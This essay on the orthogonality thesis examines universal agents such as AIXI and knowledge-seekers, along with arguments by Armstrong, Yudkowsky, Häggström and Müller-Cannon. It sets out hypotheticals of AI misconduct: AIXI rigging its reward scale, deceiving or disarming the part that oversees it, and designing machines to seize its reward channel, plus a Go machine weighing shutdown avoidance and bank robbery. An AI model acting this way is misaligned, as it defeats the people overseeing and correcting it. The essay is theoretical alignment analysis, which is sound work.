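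This change is a large concession. Suppose the goal is to fill a warehouse with diamonds, and a scale under the floor sends AIXI a reward for every gram. AIXI will bring diamonds only while that is the best way to raise the reading. If it can load the floor with gravel or rewire the scale, it will. Diamonds are an instrumental goal for it. Pairing AIXI with a different measurable goal would change what it does, but its final goal would be the same. The new wording also leaves out goals that nobody can measure, such as diamonds in a cave that no signal leaves. A footnote in the published version sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal.

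Another passage in the draft suggests a possible reply. Armstrong imagines an AI made of two parts, like a man with a gun to his head and the person holding the gun. The gunman checks whether the goal is being met and punishes the other part if it isn't, and the pair counts as a single agent with that goal. Armstrong says the gunman doesn't need to be particularly intelligent. That may be true in the case he was discussing, where the threatened part is about as capable as a human, but AIXI would probably learn to deceive or disarm a stupid gunman.

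Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, defends the thesis differently. He takes it to claim that for each goal, at least one possible agent pursues it. He grants that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and memory, can pursue only goals that are direct functions of its sensory data. AIXI-tl therefore can't have making diamonds as its goal, but this doesn't refute the thesis, because the thesis doesn't require every design to be able to pursue every goal.

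On this reading, a single universal agent can refute a claim about all minds, for instance that every intelligent agent ends up valuing only its own survival. Supporting the thesis itself takes an agent for nearly every goal. The argument then has five premises:

1. Universal agents can differ in their objectives alone.
2. Agents that differ only in this way are equally intelligent, and highly so.
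3. An agent's objective is its final goal.
4. Nearly every final goal is the objective of some universal agent.
5. If an ideal agent can combine high intelligence with a goal, so can an agent that could really exist.

### Whether only the objective varies

Ring and Orseau's four agents differ in their horizon functions as well as their objectives. The goal-seeker gives each step half the weight of the one before, and the knowledge-seeker counts only one step. Since changing the horizon can reverse a decision, some of the differences in the agents' behavior may be due to their horizons alone.

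Giving all four agents the goal-seeker's horizon removes this difference. The reward-seeker and the prediction-seeker need no other change. The knowledge-seeker also needs a utility function that scores each step separately, by the weight of the environments ruled out at that step. If the surviving weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.125, the two steps are worth 0.5 and 0.375, which add up to the total weight eliminated, 0.875. With the halving horizon, the knowledge-seeker prefers early discoveries to late ones, but it still wants discoveries. Aslanides and colleagues gave all their agents the same horizon, and the agents still behaved differently.

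The prior is harder to keep separate, because the knowledge-seeker's utility function contains it. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.1 to there being a key in a drawer, and a theorist replaces its prior with a better one that makes the key almost certain. If the utility function changes along with the prior, opening the drawer is worth almost nothing. If the theorist keeps the old function, finding the key is still worth 0.9 on the square measure, so the agent opens the drawer to find a key it is already almost certain is there. Only the agent with the updated utility function still seeks knowledge. The theorist therefore has to change a knowledge-seeker's utility function to make it better informed without changing its goal.

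The knowledge-seeker's utility function uses the prior, but neither the prior nor the planning method depends on the utility function. A theorist can therefore replace AIXI's utility function with the knowledge-seeker's and leave everything else unchanged. This substitution is enough for the argument, which compares agents at a single level of intelligence.

### Two ways to score intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure gives every policy π the score

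Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here w(ν) is the prior weight of the environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected average reward, between 0 and 1, of the policy π in ν. The sum runs over all computable environments. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because some environments always give the maximum reward and others never give any.

A reward-minimizer gets the lowest possible score, but Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, since inverting the rewards turns a minimizer into a maximizer. The score therefore does not measure skill alone.

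Knowledge-seekers score badly for another reason, which is that they are indifferent to reward. Suppose an agent knows that a canteen gives a reward of 0.9 per step and no new information, while a library gives 0.2 per step and 1 bit of information. AIXI goes to the canteen. A KL-KSA goes to the library for the information, and a reward-minimizer goes there to avoid reward. Both get the same low score, as would an incompetent reward-seeker that could not find the canteen.

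The measure also doesn't depend on how an agent chooses its actions. A table that lists AIXI's first ten moves for every possible series of percepts doesn't predict or plan anything. But if each step counts half as much as the one before, the table scores within 1/1024 of AIXI, whatever it does afterward. Leike and Hutter use this kind of memorization to show that computable policies can get arbitrarily close to the top score.

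An alternative is to judge each agent by its own goal. The formula could use the agent's utility function in place of the reward, with the result rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. AIXI, the reward-minimizer and every knowledge-seeker would then all score 1. But a motor that raises a robot's left and right arms in turn would also score 1 if its goal were to do just that, so equal scores on this measure don't show that the agents are equally intelligent.

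A more demanding test is to give an agent's machinery many different utility functions and see how well it does with each. The motor fails because it can only raise arms. AIXI and the KL-KSA do equally well because they become the same agent once they have the same utility function. This test is close to Bostrom's notion of intelligence, and by its standard, universal agents with the same prior and horizon are equally intelligent by construction. However, it assumes that an agent has a replaceable utility function, which a brain may not have.

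### AIXI explores too little

Equally skilled agents can end up with different amounts of knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains an example of why a reward-seeker may have to keep exploring forever, and a simplified version shows why AIXI stops exploring. In this version, AIXI is in a hall where it gets a reward of 0.5 per step. A trip to a door and back takes ten steps and gives no reward. If the door is open, AIXI can walk through at the end of those ten steps and get 1 per step from then on. It gives equal weight to the rewards from each of the next 100 steps.

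A trip is worth 90 if the door is open and 45 if it is locked, while staying is worth 50. If AIXI ignores later trips, it should go when the probability that the door is open exceeds 1/9. The door may open at any step, or never. Each failed trip rules out the hypotheses in which the door has already opened, and the hypotheses in which it opens later have less and less weight. Eventually the total share of these remaining door-opening hypotheses falls below 1/9, and AIXI never goes again. If the door opens after that, AIXI will stay in the hall and get half the reward it could have had.

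A KL-KSA in the same hall would keep going back to the door. As long as the door might have opened since its last visit, going there gives it a little information, while standing in the hall gives it none. After 10,000 steps, it may know that the door is open when AIXI does not. If we then swapped their utility functions, the former knowledge-seeker would collect more reward.

Whether AIXI has made a mistake depends on the standard. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI solves the problem of balancing exploration against exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly". Leike and Hutter say that acting on a universal prior does not lead to enough exploration, so AIXI never gets rid of the prior's biases. These judgments are compatible because they apply different standards. AIXI stops visiting the door when it expects another trip to lose more reward than it gains. No other plan is then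 better on average over the worlds it considers possible, although in some of those worlds it loses reward forever.

Exploring more is not always more intelligent either. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, the reward-seeker that sometimes follows the KL-KSA's policy, has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

A reward-seeking agent need not explore too little. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If the door opened at step 5,000, the agent's belief in that hypothesis never weakens while it stays in the hall, so sooner or later it picks that hypothesis and goes to the door. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that this agent's expected shortfall from the best possible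 value shrinks to 0 in every environment in its class. The agent seeks reward just as AIXI does, so the difference in exploration comes from how it decides.

This helps to assess Yudkowsky's claim that an agent can do science well without any curiosity. He argues that anyone who thinks a paperclip-maximizer would neglect electromagnetism must know a better way of making paperclips, which a sufficiently intelligent agent would also know. A critic who knows that the door has opened knows a better policy than AIXI's, but only because the critic has information that AIXI lacks. Given its beliefs, AIXI is right to stay. Curiosity could greatly change what AIXI finds out without changing how well it plans.

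### Whether chasing noise is a failing

The square and Shannon KSAs can spend eternity in front of a detuned television, which may make them seem less intelligent than the KL-KSA. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* says that the entropy-seeking agent "does not work well" in stochastic environments. This is a fair assessment of the agent as a tool for distinguishing environments, but the agent need not be making any error.

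Suppose a Shannon KSA is certain that the television produces eight equally likely patterns that carry no information about anything. It correctly predicts that it will learn nothing about its surroundings, but it keeps watching because each pattern is worth 3 bits to it. Better predictions or a longer search would not change its choice. An agent that watches because it wrongly expects the patterns to reveal the contents of a drawer will leave when it discovers its mistake. Both agents would disappoint an engineer who wanted an explorer, but only the second is evidence of poor prediction, because the first watches out of an odd preference rather than a false belief.

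### Whether the objective is a final goal

Reward, correct predictions and knowledge are final goals, although they concern the agent's own inputs and beliefs. Not every utility function amounts to a goal, since one can be written to fit any behavior, and a reward-seeker can imitate almost any other agent if its prior makes it expect punishment for acting differently. But the theorist chooses both the utility function and the prior, so there is no need to infer either from behavior.

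This variety shows that perfect planning does not commit an agent to a particular goal. But it doesn't include many of the goals people have in mind when they discuss the thesis, such as Bostrom's example of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, which is about an island rather than the agent's inputs.

Mennen's agent can do better, because its utility function takes the program that generates the world as input. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* appeared in the same year as Armstrong's draft. The draft's claim that any utility function can be plugged in is false of AIXI but roughly true of Mennen's agent. If the published paper had used an agent of that kind, it would not have needed to replace goals with reward signals.

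### Whether the family covers nearly every goal

Four agents with different goals are counterexamples to the claim that all intelligent agents want the same thing, but they cannot establish a claim about nearly all goals, since it could still be that only a few dozen goals are compatible with high intelligence. A schema is much stronger evidence because it turns every utility function of a certain kind into an agent. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function over histories.

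One commenter on Armstrong's draft doubted that any such result could cover most goals. If a goal is a ranking of possible worlds, there are uncountably many goals, but any language has only countably many descriptions, so nearly all goals are impossible to write down.

Most goals have no exact description, but if an agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, every continuous utility function can be closely approximated by one that does. Some number of opening steps determines the utility of every history to within 0.01. A finite table can assign a value to each possible opening, and an agent that maximizes the table's values loses at most 0.02 of the utility it could have had. The table may be enormous, however. With two actions and two percepts, 20 steps require about a trillion entries. Armstrong excludes goals that take five planets' worth of material to describe, and many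 of these tables would take far more.

The commenter proposed defending a more modest thesis, that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal. Universal agents support this quite directly, because if a theorist can write a simple robot's goal as a suitable utility function, putting that function into the template gives an ideal agent with the same goal.

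Armstrong's orthogonality thesis excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. The schema cannot express these goals either, because a universal agent in the basic model computes outside the environment and its utility function covers only what happens inside it. The agent could want to act as a stupid agent would, but it would use its full intelligence to work out how. The family of universal agents therefore contains no example of the exceptions that everyone in the debate accepts.

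Impossible goals are easier to include. Armstrong accepts that an intelligent agent could want to disprove a basic rule of logic within logic. Yudkowsky limits his thesis to goals that somebody could make progress on if paid to, which excludes making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. In the template, such a goal has utility 0 in every history, so all actions are equally good. It is doubtful whether an agent that may do anything is pursuing the goal.

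The largest gap is that the schema needs a utility function to start from, and nobody has written one for diamonds. But the orthogonality thesis is about which agents can exist, so it doesn't depend on whether people can specify their goals.

### From ideal agents to possible ones

Every universal agent needs more computing power than any physical machine could have, and it may also do worse in our world than a simpler agent. Hibbard wrote in 2014 that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, because it lacked the knowledge about Earth that Google's driving system started with. He also mentioned Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment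 that rewards exactly what it does and punishes the alternatives.

Armstrong mentions AIXI-tl as a computable agent that approximates AIXI's efficiency. AIXI-tl considers programs up to a certain length and searches for proofs that they never overestimate the reward they will get. At each step, it runs the programs that passed and follows the one with the highest estimate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows how this can fail completely. A universal machine can run a background search for a contradiction in arithmetic and output an impossibly high estimate if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never ends and the machine works normally. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXI-tl cannot prove that any program's estimates are sound, and it has no program to follow. This is a serious problem for AIXI-tl, but not for orthogonality, because it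 doesn't favor one source of reward over another.

Armstrong proposes a thought experiment to get from ideal agents to real ones. A super-agent like AIXI, whose resources are too great for it to exist, has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish some goal G. It would use its vast intelligence to design the most effective AI possible. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must therefore say that for some G even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years and huge resources.

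Only finitely many programs fit on a given computer, so at least one of them is the best at bringing about G, whether or not a super-agent finds it. The thought experiment does not establish how good that program is. If every bounded agent were bad at pursuing G, the super-agent would return the least bad one.

The best program for G also need not have G as its final goal. If a super-agent wanted paperclips in a town where people would pay only for paperclips, the most effective machine it could build might be one that wanted money. Armstrong defines a goal only by outcomes, so this machine would count as wanting paperclips while it stayed in that town, but it would stop making them if it moved somewhere else.

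A further difficulty is that the goals in the original family are about the agent that has them. If the super-agent is AIXI, it maximizes its own reward, so it will design a machine that protects or seizes AIXI's reward channel. If it is a KL-KSA, it will design a research assistant that brings it information, and the assistant need not be a knowledge-seeker itself. To get a bounded knowledge-seeker, a theorist would instead have to give the super-agent the goal of building a machine that learns as much as possible. That is a goal about the world, so the super-agent has to be more like Mennen's agent than like AIXI.

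Yudkowsky instead argues by comparison. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. He infers that an agent that simply wanted paperclips could make them just as well. This is the strong form of his thesis, that pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. It would be false if wanting paperclips required a mental defect that kept the agent from noticing how pointless they were, because an agent that made them for pay would then be better at it.

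### Whether real agents could keep their goals

A universal agent's utility function stays fixed while it learns. Even the versions that can rewrite their own code judge every change by their current utility function, and they foresee the effects perfectly. A real machine might not be able to do this. Another commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that opponents of orthogonality could accept that an efficient agent with goal G can exist but argue that it is unstable. If its values drift at all, they could say, it soon moves away from G and toward some "right" goal. The super-agent argument doesn't answer this objection unless the most effective design is also stable.

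Yudkowsky reports a more specific version, which he cautiously attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In this version, only some goals can remain stable when a powerful system with limited resources reflects on itself, perhaps because such a system can adequately supervise its own retraining only with direct functions of its sense data. Christiano thought this possibility deserved a significant probability, though he did not consider it the most likely one.

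For example, a machine that retrains part of itself has to check that the new part still serves its goal. A machine whose goal is reward can compare the rewards it receives before and after, but one whose goal is diamonds has to judge the results using its own concept of a diamond, which the retraining may have altered. The reward-seeker might then keep its goal through many rounds of retraining, while the diamond-seeker gradually came to pursue something else, such as objects that look like diamonds to its sensors.

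If this hypothesis is true, whether a real agent could keep a goal would depend on whether the goal is about percepts or about the world, even though this distinction makes no difference to how well an ideal agent plans. Universal agents provide no evidence for or against it, because their utility functions are never at risk from retraining.

Yudkowsky's reply is that theorists have also described agents that reason about their own successors and keep their goals. In early 2017, the best of these designs needed computing time that was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered, and all of them allowed a free choice of utility function. A critic therefore has to claim that efficient versions are possible for some goals but not for others, and Yudkowsky knows of no reason to expect that. The reply has some force, but these designs are extremely far from practical.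 If a statement of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 10 takes 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. Designs that people could actually run might have quite different limits.

### Whether understanding changes what an agent wants

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that high intelligence itself might lead an agent to revise its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out their argument and replies to it. Müller and Cannon object that warnings about superintelligent AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control is about general intelligence, which includes every important human ability. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve whatever goal one has. They argue that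 a generally intelligent agent could also reason about ethics, so it might see that its goal was bad.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. The machine is supposed to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why it would not also realize that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

Häggström answers that the machine could reflect, but would need some standard for comparing goals. Its only standard is its present goal, and a machine that stops caring about Go will usually win fewer games. The machine could also understand that killing everyone would increase suffering, and not care. Häggström sees no aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample.

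Müller and Cannon could say that universal agents support only the instrumental version of the thesis, since these agents are about as pure a case of instrumental intelligence as anyone could construct. But their understanding is broad by ordinary standards. If philosophers are computable processes, AIXI could learn to predict every move in a debate about ethics, including the arguments that would convince the audience, without any change to its utility function. Yudkowsky notes that a critic can always deny that such an agent truly understands what is right. The critic should then say what the agent would fail to predict or achieve as a result, and for a universal agent it is hard to think of anything.

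The best hope for a critic of the orthogonality thesis is what Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn, and that compels any agent who knows it to act accordingly. Häggström doubts this, but admits that his reasoning is slightly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The mathematics of universal agents removes the circularity for ideal agents. A fixed utility function is demonstrably consistent with perfect prediction and planning, so no amount of these two abilities can compel an agent to be moral. The processes that could produce real intelligent agents might still not leave their goals fixed.

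Häggström, crediting Armstrong, describes an agent that revises its goals as moving through the space of possible goals, where it may eventually stop. It can stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the one correct morality if the Tall Order is true. There might also be an intermediate number of stopping points, or none. Universal agents are at one extreme, since they stay wherever they start. Christiano's hypothesis is an intermediate case, and its stopping points might not include any goals that are good for people.

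Jessica Taylor takes another intermediate position, the "obliqueness thesis". She denies that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which are independent of it. The knowledge-seeker is a small example of how the two can mix, because a better prior changes what counts as a discovery. The example is mild, since "find out what you don't know" describes the agent's goal before and after the change. A stronger example would be an agent whose goal had no description that still applied after it learned more, so that nobody could say whether it still wanted the same thing. De Blanc's agent comes close to this if its goal is to stand in the second location of a corridor that turns out to have five locations instead of four.
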